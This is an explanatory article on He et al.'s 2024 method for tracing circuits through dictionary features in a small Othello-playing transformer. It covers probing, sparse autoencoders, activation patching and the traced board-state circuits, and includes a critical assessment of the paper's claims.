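# Patch-free circuit discovery with dictionary features in Othello-GPT (He et al., 2024)

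## Othello-GPT and circuit analysis before February 2024

In February 2024, Zhengfu He, Xuyang Ge and four colleagues in the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University posted the preprint *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They proposed a way to trace how a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, arrives at an output. Their method breaks the model's internal activations into simple features, then follows those features backwards through the network's weights, without having to alter activations and rerun the model. They tried it on a small transformer that had learned to play legal moves in the board game Othello.

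The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field whose researchers try to reverse engineer neural networks into parts that a person can understand.

### The game and the model

Two players play Othello on an 8-by-8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with two discs of each colour in the centre, and black moves first. A player must place each new disc so that it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then turns the trapped discs over.

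C3, C4 and C5 are three squares in a row. If C3 has a white disc, C4 has a black disc and C5 is empty, White can play C5. This traps the black disc between two white ones and turns it white. If C3 were empty, this line would not make C5 a legal move for White.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on transcripts of such games. Each transcript lists only the squares played. The vocabulary has 60 entries, one for every square except the four in the centre, and the network's only task is to predict the next move from the moves so far. Most of their work used 20 million games of random legal moves, so the network could learn which moves are legal but not any strategy.

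A list of moves shows which squares have discs on them, but not what colour those discs are now. A disc that White put on C3 at move 6 may have turned black at move 9 and white again at move 14, and whether White can play C5 at move 16 depends on the disc's colour at that point. To get the legal moves right, the network has to compute something equivalent to the board state.

The network could also have memorised the games. To test for this, Li and colleagues removed every game that opens with C5, a quarter of all possible games, from the training data and trained the network afresh. Its top predicted move was still illegal only 0.02% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the network trained on the full data and about 93% for an untrained network.

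### Reading the board with probes

Li and colleagues next tested whether the network represents the board internally. The usual tool for this is a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal activations to predict some property, in this case whether each square is empty, black or white. A linear probe can only use weighted sums of the activations. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29% on an untrained network. A two-layer, non-linear probe reduced the error to 1.7%. They concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

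Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) overturned that conclusion about a year later in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They used the same network but trained their linear probe to label squares as mine, theirs or empty, relative to the player at that point in the game, instead of black, white or empty. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6% at the best layer. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) reported nearly the same accuracies, about 75% and 99.5%, in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*.

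The labels matter so much because the network plays both sides in turn, and the legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. Recovering "black" from "mine" also requires knowing whose turn it is. The disc is black if it is mine and I am Black, or if it is theirs and I am White. This is an exclusive-or, which no linear function can compute. He and colleagues call a disc "mine" if it has the colour of the player who has just moved, while Hazineh and colleagues use the word for the side about to move, but a linear probe works equally well with either convention. The finding has held up since. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and concluded that they all induce the board layout.

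A probe only shows a correlation, so these researchers also edited the activations to test whether the predicted moves changed to match. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" or "theirs" direction to the activations to flip one disc in the network's internal board, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10 with it, which shows that the board directions affect the output, at least in a network of that size.

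Editing the board state encoded in a smaller Othello model's activations may not change its moves. Hazineh and colleagues trained a one-layer model whose board state a linear probe could read, but editing that state did not steer the moves. Even in the eight-layer network, edits at the last two layers had no effect, although the probes were close to their most accurate there. Activations can therefore contain information that the network does not use at that point.

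A probe, with or without edits, also does not show how the network computes the board. Nanda and colleagues had a partial answer. Heads in the first attention layer pass on which squares already have discs. Some heads attend only to one player's moves, and others only to the opponent's. A linear probe could also read which discs had just flipped. But they had not traced the computation from the list of moves to the flipped discs to the board. They also found that late in the game the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board, so the full board cannot completely explain how it finds legal moves.

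### The parts of a transformer

At every position in the move list a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as a vector for the move at that position, and each layer then adds to it twice:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_h \text{Att}_h(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

The first addition comes from the attention heads, the only parts that carry information from one position to another. Each head has a QK circuit, which determines how much the current position draws on each earlier one, and a separate OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from there. The second addition comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works within a single position. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. After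 the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into a score, or logit, for each possible move.

The residual stream is the sum of the components' outputs, so any linear function of it splits exactly into one contribution per component. He et al. build on this linear structure, citing *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021).

A sum of layer contributions can still mislead if the contributions cancel. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the contributions of neighbouring layers in seven families of language models. In five of them, each layer tended to undo part of the previous layer's contribution. The average cosine similarity between neighbours was about −0.2, whereas unrelated contributions would give roughly zero. GPT-2, whose design Othello-GPT follows, did not show this pattern. The researchers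 suspect that dropout, the random switching-off of units during training, may be the reason. He and colleagues trained their own Othello model without dropout, so its layers may not behave like GPT-2's.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Splitting the stream by component is coarse because the output of one MLP layer is still a vector of a hundred or more numbers, and any one of them may not represent anything. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gives a possible reason: a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them.

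Two dimensions can store three features if each feature is represented by an arrow of length one and the arrows are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, measuring the activation along the three arrows gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative readings to zero gives the right answer. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works as long as features rarely coincide. As the textbook treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, rare features can therefore be packed together with little error, while frequent or important ones tend to get directions that overlap less with others.

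If activations really are built this way, one can try to recover the arrows. This is the reasoning behind *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), and He and colleagues adopt it. They look for a dictionary of directions such that any activation $x$ is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them:

$$x \approx \sum_i w_i \mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the unit vector in the direction of feature $i$, and $w_i \ge 0$ is how strongly that feature is active on this input. The dictionary holds more directions than $x$ has dimensions, so many different sums would fit $x$. The sum must also have as few nonzero $w_i$ as possible.

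A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such a dictionary. Its encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero, which yields the weights $w_i$. Its decoder adds up the corresponding directions to rebuild $x$. Training minimises

$$\Big\|x - \sum_i w_i \mathbf{d}_i\Big\|^2 + \alpha \sum_i w_i$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, penalises the sum of the weights rather than the number of active features, because a count has zero gradient almost everywhere and gradient descent can't minimise it. A larger $\alpha$ leads to fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. Researchers call the average number of active features L0.

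In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied dictionary learning to a one-layer language model at the AI company Anthropic and extracted many interpretable features. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, they found more than 4,000 features in a layer of 512 neurons. A dictionary of this kind lists features but doesn't show how they connect, which is the question He and colleagues took up.

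### Activation patching and its problems

Interpretability researchers call a set of connected parts that carries out one task a circuit, and by early 2024 they mostly found circuits by activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023) illustrate the method in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. Researchers first run the model on the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store all its activations. They then run it on the same prompt with "The Colosseum" as the subject. Finally, they repeat the Colosseum run, but overwrite the output of one component with its stored value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component probably matters for the answer. Researchers can measure the effect by how far the patch restores the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome", from 0 (no change) to 1 (fully restored), and then repeat the procedure for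 every other component.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) used a combination of causal interventions to identify 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to determine who receives something in a sentence. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) automated this kind of search. On a task where the model completes a year with a later one, the paper's algorithm kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

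He and colleagues start from three complaints about patching. The first is that it can put a model into a state that no ordinary input would produce. How bad this is depends on the replacement value. Overwriting an activation with zeros or random noise is cruder than using a value from another natural prompt. Zhang and Nanda found that using noise and using another prompt could identify different components as important. They recommended using another prompt, and offered tentative evidence that noise disrupts the mechanism under study.

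Natural replacement values do not remove the problem entirely. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example. Suppose a model's normal activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both normal, but patching the first coordinate of the first point into the second gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc. They measured such shifts for several common methods, including replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and stressed that many of the shifts may be harmless.

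The harm seems small in the older models. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for interventions that gave the expected answer only by pushing the activity of individual units outside its range on natural inputs. These made up at most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and Pythia models. In the newer Qwen2.5-7B, they made up about 30% of successes for one deliberately restricted search method on one grammar task. The check cannot reliably detect unnatural combinations of individually normal values, so these figures may be too low. Still, there is better evidence that the problem raised in the first complaint can occur than that it often produces wrong circuits.

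The second complaint has firmer evidence. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers one at a time from a language model with 7 billion parameters while it recalled facts. A later attention layer often contributed more in response, and later MLP layers that normally suppress the leading answer suppressed it less. In the middle layers, these reactions made up for about 70% of the loss, so judging a layer by the damage its removal did would badly underrate it. The result does less to refute patching than to show that a part's contribution is different from the effect of removing it. He and colleagues set out to measure the contribution.

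The third complaint is that patching needs a new run for every component tested, which is manageable for a few hundred attention heads but much less so for dictionaries with a thousand features at every layer. He et al. call this computation "quadratic" in their introduction, though their comparison table lists $n$ model runs to test $n$ earlier features against one later feature. The quadratic figure makes sense if one repeats the test for every later feature.

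Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, had already replaced the separate runs with a linear estimate that takes less computation. It multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, so two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every connection. On average across their tasks, this recovered known circuits better than existing automated methods. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, describes attribution patching as a response to the amount of computation that separate runs require. He and colleagues' table compares their method with two forms of full patching, but not with attribution patching.

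## How the method traces one feature to earlier features

Suppose a dictionary feature is strongly active at move 20 of an Othello game. The method identifies which earlier features, at that move or previous ones, made it active, and how much each contributed. It writes the residual stream as a sum of features and passes each term separately through the weights of the next component. This gives exact contributions if the component is linear, so much of the method consists of holding some quantity constant to make a non-linear component linear.

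### Where to train the dictionaries

He et al. train separate dictionaries on the word embedding (the vector for the move itself), the output of each attention layer and the output of each MLP layer, so a six-layer model needs 13 dictionaries. The residual stream is the sum of these vectors and one that encodes the position in the move list. Each feature is named after its source. For example, L4M319 is feature 319 in the dictionary for the MLP of layer 4, with layers counted from 0, and an A in place of the M means attention.

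Earlier researchers had mostly put their dictionaries elsewhere. One option is the residual stream, where a dictionary lists everything the model has computed up to that point. This is intuitive but makes tracing awkward. A single dictionary for all layers has to fit activations whose distribution shifts with depth. If each layer has its own dictionary, one can't find what a layer added by subtracting the features before it from the features after it, because the two lists first have to be matched. For example, "C3 is mine" might be feature 17 before the layer and feature 402 after it.

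Bricken et al. had used the hidden layer of the MLP, which is wider than the stream (512 neurons versus 128 dimensions in the Othello model). He et al. estimate that a dictionary there needs about 4 to 16 times as many parameters. They also point out that the matrix from the hidden layer back to the stream has to discard some directions, so the dictionary could contain features that don't affect the rest of the model. These arguments are reasonable, but the paper has no experiment comparing the circuits found with dictionaries trained in each candidate place.

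With dictionaries on every output, the stream at one token becomes a single long sum. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, a follow-up from the same team, write it out in full:

$$x = \sum_{m}\Big(\sum_k w^m_k\,\mathbf{d}^m_k + \varepsilon^m\Big) + p$$

Here $m$ runs over the earlier components, $w^m_k$ and $\mathbf{d}^m_k$ are the strengths and directions from each component's dictionary, and $p$ is the position vector. The term $\varepsilon^m$ is the part of component $m$'s output that its dictionary doesn't reconstruct. The 2024 Othello paper omits these errors and writes "approximately equal". The errors accumulate because each dictionary adds its own. The last MLP layer of a six-layer model has 12 dictionaries before it, so its input contains 12 error terms that nobody can interpret.

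### Attention outputs

Before any component reads the residual stream, the model applies LayerNorm, which subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The subtraction is linear, but the division is not, because every feature affects the standard deviation. He et al. compute the standard deviation from the actual input and treat it as a constant. This leaves the output unchanged and lets each feature pass through LayerNorm independently of the others. Earlier work had used the same technique to attribute logits to components.

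Treating the standard deviation as a constant ignores how removing a feature would change it. If removing a feature lowered the standard deviation from 2 to 1.5, everything else in the normalised stream would become a third larger. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, describes how much this can matter in language models. Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair, the kind of compensation that McGrath and colleagues had observed, and found that LayerNorm explains about 30% of it among the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects. Excluding such reactions suits He and colleagues' aim of measuring contributions.

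Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify treating a head's QK and OV circuits separately. They imagine running an attention-only model once to record its attention weights, then running it again with those weights fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

The same trick works for a dictionary feature. Let $Y$ be a feature in the dictionary of some attention layer, with encoder row $\mathbf{e}_Y$ and encoder constant $b_Y$. Its value at token $i$, before the encoder sets negative results to zero, is

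$$\tilde{w}_{Y,i} \approx b_Y + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} \sum_k A^h_{ij}\; w_{k,j}\; \mathbf{e}_Y W_O^h W_V^h \mathbf{d}_k$$

The sums run over heads $h$, tokens $j$ and all features $k$ from earlier components. $A^h_{ij}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to token $j$, and $W_O^h W_V^h$ is the head's OV circuit. Each term is the contribution of one earlier feature, at one token, through one head. For example, an attention weight of 0.5, an earlier feature strength of 3 and a product $\mathbf{e}_Y W_O^h W_V^h \mathbf{d}_k$ of 0.4 give a contribution of 0.5 × 3 × 0.4 = 0.6. When $Y$ is active, its value before the encoder's last step is positive and that step leaves it unchanged, so the contributions, the constant and the dictionary errors add up to $Y$'s activation.

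Contributions can be negative, so a single one can exceed the total, and a large percentage doesn't mean that a feature explains nearly everything. Ge and colleagues traced a feature in GPT-2 small that is active inside square brackets. An earlier feature for the opening bracket contributed 104% of the traced feature's activation at one token and 314% at another, after a nested pair of brackets had closed. A feature for closing brackets contributed negatively.

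### Attention scores

The OV step takes the attention weights as given. To find out where they come from, He and colleagues decompose the score that a head computes for each pair of tokens:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j \approx \sum_k \sum_l w_{k,i}\, w_{l,j}\;\mathbf{d}_k^{\top} W_{QK}\, \mathbf{d}_l$$

The attention score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each token's vector when the other is fixed, so it splits into contributions from pairs of features, one from the current token and one from the token it attends to. For example, a pair might be "this is a black move" at token 14 and "this is a white move" at token 13. If that pair makes a large positive contribution, it pushes the head to attend from a player's move to the opponent's.

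The paper estimates that each residual stream has about 1,000 active features. A single score would then involve about a million pairs, so in practice one looks only at the pairs that contribute most to it.

A more serious limit is that scores are not yet attention weights. The model converts them with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total over all the tokens available:

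$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}$$

If two tokens have attention scores of 3 and 1, their weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. If a feature of the current token adds 2 to both scores, they become 5 and 3, but the weights don't change. The decomposition would still list that feature among the main contributors to the first score. The weights depend on how each score compares with the others, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure doesn't explain this comparison. Elhage and colleagues had found a related problem, that QK weights are not comparable between queries and have no clearly right normalisation.

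### MLP layers and Approximate Direct Contribution

Let $W_{in}$ and $W_{out}$ be the two matrices of an MLP layer. The common activation functions for the neurons between them all have the form $z \cdot \sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the neuron's input and $\sigma(z)$ is a gate. For ReLU, the gate is 1 if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. For GELU and SiLU, it rises gradually from 0 to 1 as $z$ increases.

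He and colleagues hold the gate constant. They define the Approximate Direct Contribution (ADC) of an earlier feature with strength $c_k$ and direction $\mathbf{d}_k$ to an MLP feature $Y$ as

$$\text{ADC}(c_k \mathbf{d}_k) = \mathbf{e}_Y W_{out}\Big( (W_{in}\, c_k \mathbf{d}_k) \odot \sigma(W_{in}\, x) \Big)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying neuron by neuron. The part of the formula outside the gate contains only the feature under study, while the gate uses the complete input $x$, with every feature present. Once the biases and dictionary errors are included, the contributions add up exactly to the value of $Y$ before its own ReLU. The approximation lies in reading each one as that feature's effect, because without the feature some gates might have had different values.

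For ReLU, the gate equals the slope of the function, except at zero, where the slope is undefined. ADC therefore equals a feature's strength times the gradient of $Y$ with respect to that strength, which is the kind of estimate attribution patching makes. For GELU and SiLU, the slope has an extra term, so ADC differs from this estimate.

The connections depend on the input because the gates do. An earlier feature may contribute strongly to $Y$ in one position of the game and nothing in another, even though it is equally strong in both. Ge and colleagues later gave this as their reason for replacing MLP layers with transcoders, sparse substitutes whose connections stay constant across inputs. An ADC circuit describes how the model computed a feature on one input and may not hold for others.

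### An AND gate and an OR gate

A neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(a+b+c-2)$ is an AND gate for three features that are each 0 or 1. When all three are 1, the ReLU is active and outputs 1. ADC gives each input a contribution of 1 and the bias a contribution of −2, which add up to the output. Patching also gives each input an effect of 1, because removing any one of them lowers the output from 1 to 0. Both methods therefore identify the right three features. This case matters for Othello because recognising a flipped disc means combining information about at least three squares in a line.

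An OR gate, such as $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-a-b)$, is harder to attribute. When $a$ and $b$ are both 1, the sum inside the ReLU is −1, so the ReLU gives 0 and the output is 1. Both inputs reach the output only through this inactive ReLU, so each has an ADC of 0, and the method attributes the whole output to the constant 1.

Removing one input at a time doesn't help here. With only $a$ or only $b$ removed, the sum inside is 0 and the output is still 1. Only removing both brings the output to 0. He and colleagues note that neither their method nor patching can identify both inputs of an OR gate.

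He et al. took the example from Conmy et al., who had built a one-layer toy transformer with an OR gate to test their algorithms. Conmy et al.'s patching algorithm removes connections permanently as it goes. It removed one of the gate's two inputs but kept the other, because removing both would have changed the output. A gradient-based method found neither input.

ADC fails in more cases than patching does. Let $a$ be 1.5 and $b$ be 0. The sum inside is −0.5, so the gate is closed and ADC still gives $a$ no credit. But removing $a$ lowers the output from 1 to 0, so patching detects its effect. In general, an earlier feature can raise a later one either by activating neurons that promote it or by suppressing neurons that inhibit it. ADC handles activation well but misses suppression whenever it is complete, because the silenced neuron's gate is then 0.

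He et al. argue that this blind spot is tolerable because suppressing an inhibiting neuron only removes a negative contribution. If nothing promotes the feature, its activation can't exceed what the model's constant terms allow. They report that ADC gave interpretable decompositions for most MLP features and attributed little to constants, but they don't say how many features they checked.

He et al. show one failure, on feature L4M319, where ADC attributed the activation mainly to the decoder biases of two dictionaries, L4A and L3M. A decoder bias is a constant that a dictionary adds to every reconstruction, so it can't explain why the feature is active on this input and not on others. He et al. conjecture that some neuron in the layer acts as an OR gate, though they don't identify one. Ge and colleagues removed the decoder bias when they trained their dictionaries for GPT-2, to make circuit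 analysis simpler. Doing so here would have removed the misleading entry, but it wouldn't have fixed whatever made ADC miss the real contributors.

### From a logit back to the moves

These steps combine into a search that runs backwards through the model. The search can start from the logit for a move, which is a linear function of the final residual stream once LayerNorm's standard deviation is fixed. The output matrix's row for that move replaces $\mathbf{e}_Y$ in the calculation. The logit then decomposes into contributions from features in all the earlier layers, and the search follows the feature that contributes most. If a chosen feature comes from an MLP layer, ADC traces it to earlier features at the same token. If it comes from an attention layer, the OV step traces it to features at the same and previous tokens, and the QK step helps explain why the head attended to them. The search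 repeats until it reaches the embeddings of individual moves.

The method can also trace any feature in the middle of the model back to any earlier one. He et al. call the result a local circuit. Local circuits were less common because activation patching usually measures changes in the model's final output.

Researchers can split an OV contribution by attention head and an ADC by neuron to see which heads or neurons account for a connection.

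The choice of which contributors to follow affects how much of the computation a circuit covers. If the chosen features account for 60% of the value at every step, the paths that remain after four steps account for 0.6⁴, or about 13%, of the original activation. The paper sets no threshold for how much the chosen features should account for and has no automatic rule for pruning. Ge and colleagues describe selecting features by hand as useful for small local circuits but laborious at scale.

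### Comparison with patching

He et al. recommend their method as an efficient alternative to patching, which removes features, though they "do not claim overwhelming superiority" over it. Causal patching deletes an earlier feature and reruns everything after it, so the change can affect the layers in between. Direct patching carries every earlier feature except one straight to the component of interest and runs only that component. He et al. argue that it makes little difference whether the removed feature is set to zero or to its average value, because a sparse feature is usually zero.

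Direct patching should give the same answer as the decomposition for the attention steps, because both use the same linear structure, so only ADC needed a test. He et al. sampled 10 input sequences and took the three most active features in each of the six MLP layers, which gave 180 features. For each one, they listed the five most important earlier features according to ADC and according to direct patching. The average intersection over union, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was 0.68.

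Two lists of five that share four features have an intersection over union of 4/6, or 0.67, so the methods typically agreed on about four of the five. With hundreds of candidates, agreement by chance would be close to zero. ADC therefore finds mostly the same contributors as direct patching, at least for the most active features. The test compares only which features are on the lists, not how large their contributions were, and an average doesn't show how often the lists disagreed badly. Direct patching can also miss contributors, as with OR gates, and in those cases agreement with it isn't evidence that ADC is correct.

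The efficiency claim is weaker than the abstract suggests, because the gain is only over causal patching. By the paper's own comparison, the new method and direct patching both run a single component a number of times proportional to $n$, the number of earlier features, while causal patching runs the whole model each time. For a model with six attention layers and six MLP layers, running one component instead of all of them might reduce computation by a factor of around ten, and by more in a deeper model.

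The paper also wrongly calls this amount of computation optimal. Attribution patching needs the same few passes however many features one tests, though Anthropic notes that attribution patching's estimates are not always accurate. ADC can also take less computation than the comparison implies. With the gates fixed, one can multiply $\mathbf{e}_Y$, $W_{out}$, the gates and $W_{in}$ together once to get a single vector of 128 numbers for the Othello model. The contribution of any earlier feature is then the dot product of its direction with that vector, times the feature's strength.

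He and colleagues also list both forms of patching as suffering from out-of-distribution activations, and their own method as free of the problem. The claim about patching is too broad, because the evidence they cite, from Zhang and Nanda, concerns random noise. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to a repeated name in GPT-2 small, an attention head that normally helps to detect the repetition lost most of its usual attention pattern and appeared to harm the model's performance. This did not happen when they replaced the name with another one from the same sentence, which keeps the prompt natural. The claim about the new method is correct, because the method never puts an altered activation into the model. This also means that a traced circuit remains a hypothesis about what the model would do without one of its features until someone removes that feature and checks.

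## What the authors found inside Othello-GPT

He and colleagues trained their own Othello-GPT with 6 layers, a residual stream of width 128, 512 neurons in each MLP layer and about 1.2 million parameters. The network Li and colleagues had released is about 20 times larger, with 8 layers and a width of 512. He and colleagues used fewer layers to cut down on repetitive experiments. They left out dropout because it encourages a network to store the same information in several places, which makes circuits harder to trace.

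He and colleagues trained their small model on about a billion game sequences, and it reached an accuracy of 99.5%. They give 99.9% for the original Othello-GPT and say that their changes did not sacrifice performance. But Li and colleagues reported an error rate of 0.01% for the original, which is an accuracy of 99.99%. If the 99.5% and 99.99% figures both measure how often the top prediction is legal, the small model makes about 50 times as many illegal moves as the original.

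He and colleagues don't report editing the board state inside this model to check that its moves depend on that state, and rely on the earlier work instead. Hazineh and colleagues found that a four-layer model with one attention head per layer responded to such edits much as their eight-layer model did, so six layers are probably enough for the moves to depend on the board state.

### The dictionaries

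Each of the 13 dictionaries has 1,024 features for a vector of 128 numbers. About 75% of the features are dead, meaning they were not active on any of 50,000 test inputs. This leaves about 256 live features per dictionary.

The reconstructions are nearly perfect, which He and colleagues list as a limitation because it suggests that they set the sparsity penalty too low. The high average number of active features, L0, also suggests this. In the late MLP layers, L0 approaches 128, the width of the residual stream, whereas Bricken and colleagues typically had 10 to 20 active features for a layer of 512 neurons.

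A dictionary can reach numbers like these even if its directions mean nothing. For example, any 128 perpendicular directions and their 128 opposites can reconstruct every possible activation exactly, as a sum of at most 128 of the 256 directions with positive weights. So the low reconstruction error in the late MLP layers is not evidence that the directions there mean anything. That evidence has to come from the inputs that activate each feature.

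He and colleagues attribute the L0 in the tens partly to their training procedure but mostly to the game. A sentence involves only a few of the things a language model knows about, while every Othello position involves all 64 squares. They also observed that features are active more often as the game goes on and the board becomes more complex. This explanation is plausible, but a higher penalty might still have given cleaner features, and they expect that it would.

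### How they labelled the features

To find out what a feature represents, He and colleagues took 1.2 million board states and kept the 2,048 on which the feature was most active. Looking at the boards one by one made patterns hard to see and easy to imagine, so they built an interface with seven summary plots. These show:

- which colour had just moved
- where the move was
- which moves were legal next
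- who owned each square
- which discs had just flipped
- which squares were empty
- how long the game had lasted.

The ownership plot gives each square a total over 2,048 boards. A board raises the total by 1 if the square holds a disc of the player who has just moved, and lowers it by 1 if the square holds an opposing disc. A total near 2,048 means the square was "mine" on almost every board. A total near 0 could mean that the square was usually empty or that the two players held it equally often, and the plot of empty squares shows which.

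The paper labels squares inconsistently. Its text numbers the columns from 1, its board diagram numbers them from 0, and the caption of a later diagram shifts three squares one column to the left. The labels below follow the board diagram, with rows a to h from bottom to top and columns 0 to 7. Counting from 0, b-4, c-3 and d-2 are tiles 12, 19 and 26. The opening move that Li and colleagues call C5 is c-4 in this notation.

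He and colleagues used the interface to label the simple feature L0A622 "current move = f-1", because the current move was at f-1 in all 2,048 of the examples that activated it most strongly.

Labels of this kind describe only a feature's strongest activations and may fit the weaker ones badly. If a late MLP dictionary has 256 live features and 128 of them are active at a time, the average live feature is active on about half of all inputs. That would be 600,000 of the 1.2 million board states, of which the interface summarises about one in 300.

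### Feature types by depth

He and colleagues describe four groups of features, which appear at different depths.

| Type | Where they found many | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Current move | L0A and L0M, also L1M to L3M | L0A53: the move is at g-3. L0M996: the move is at a-4 and flips the disc above it |
| Piece mine or theirs | L1A to L4M | L1M158: e-2 is mine. L1A626: f-1 is theirs |
| Empty cell | L5A | L5A336: c-3 is empty |
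| Legal move | L5M | L5M733: b-3 is legal |

The model follows a sensible order for the task. It starts from the latest move, computes which squares each player owns, and ends with the legal moves. The legal-move features in the last layer add directly to the logits of the corresponding moves.

Dictionary features for empty cells seem to appear surprisingly late, given that Nanda and colleagues could read whether a square was empty with 98.9% accuracy after the first attention layer of the larger model. The two findings are compatible, because a probe on the residual stream can use everything the model has computed so far, while a dictionary on one layer's output covers only what that layer adds. The early layers may also encode emptiness indirectly, by marking which squares have been played. Nanda and colleagues found that the direction first-layer heads write when a square has been played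 is nearly opposite to the probe's "empty" direction, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86. A dictionary feature can't have a negative weight, so an early dictionary might contain "c-3 has been played" and leave "c-3 is empty" implicit.

He and colleagues write that dictionary learning "finds *all* types of features" that the earlier probing work had found. The claim is about types rather than individual features. Nanda and colleagues' probe has 192 directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares, and they trained further probes for flipped discs. He and colleagues give nine examples in their catalogue and say that there are "many" of each type. They don't count how many squares have a "mine" feature or an "empty" feature, or how many live features they could not interpret. Their flip features also differ from the probed ones. L0M996 combines a flip with a particular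 move, whereas the probe detects a flipped disc whatever move caused it.

They also stress that the dictionaries learned these features without supervision. The autoencoder was trained without being given information about squares or colours, but labelling the features was less open-ended. The seven plots mostly show properties that earlier researchers had probed for, so a feature for something else, such as a disc that the opponent is about to trap, would be hard to recognise.

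### A circuit that assembles part of the board

He and colleagues then traced three circuits. They selected examples "with clean structures" and "claim no universal understanding of Othello-GPT", although they write in the introduction that the results reveal a large part of the model's information flow. All three circuits lie in the first three layers and none reaches a logit, so they concern how the model computes the board state, not how it then predicts legal moves.

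For the first circuit, He et al. gave the model a randomly chosen game and took the most active feature in attention layer 2, L2A474. At this point in the game, White has just played b-4 as move 8, which trapped the black disc on c-3 and turned it white. White discs are therefore "mine" and black discs are "theirs". L2A474 represents d-3 and five adjacent squares, with c-3, d-2 and d-4 as mine and c-2, d-3 and e-4 as theirs.

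Its three largest contributors come from three different moves:

- **Move 6:** L1M179 represents d-2 as mine. White made this move too, so d-2 is still mine at move 8.
- **Move 7:** L1M755 represents c-2, d-3 and e-4 as mine. Black made this move, so these squares are theirs at move 8.
- **Move 8:** L1M379 represents c-3 and d-4 as mine. The model has already registered that c-3 has flipped.

Head 5 carries the contributions from moves 6 and 8, and head 2 carries the contribution from move 7. From the attention patterns, He and colleagues speculate that head 5 attends to the player's own moves and head 2 to the opponent's.

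Such a division is useful because a head's OV circuit applies the same matrix to every token it attends to, so one head can't copy "mine" as "mine" from one move and as "theirs" from the next. Two heads can do this together if each attends to only one player's moves. Heads like these are common in Othello models. In the eight-layer model of Hazineh and colleagues, almost every head in the third and fourth layers attended to only one side's moves.

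For each of the three contributors, one head accounted for 105% to 113% of the contribution that passed through the layer. The other heads each contributed close to zero, and their total was slightly negative.

The three contributors cover all six squares, but they account for only a small part of L2A474's activation. The rest comes from features that the paper doesn't name. He and colleagues say that most of these have the same or nearly the same meaning, because the model's features are redundant even without dropout. They don't say how small the part is or how many of the other features they checked. The circuit therefore shows one route, probably a typical one, by which the information reaches L2A474.

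Copying from earlier moves also risks bringing along outdated information. At move 7, c-3 was still black, so a head that attends to move 7 may copy the information that c-3 is "theirs". Newer features such as L1M379 then have to outweigh it. He and colleagues suggest that the model may make wrong moves when they don't, but left this idea for future work.

### A head that attends to the opponent's moves

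The second circuit concerns how a head comes to attend to only one player's moves. Head 0 of attention layer 1 attends to the opponent's moves on most inputs. He and colleagues decomposed its attention score from token 14, a black move, to token 13, a white one. (Black moves first, so the tokens in this example must count from 0.)

The features that contributed most all indicated the colour of the move. At token 13 they were the position vector, L0M847 and L0A659, which indicate a white move. At token 14 they were the position vector and L0A195, which indicate a black one. Position indicates colour because the players normally alternate, so one plays the odd-numbered moves and the other the even-numbered ones unless someone has had to pass.

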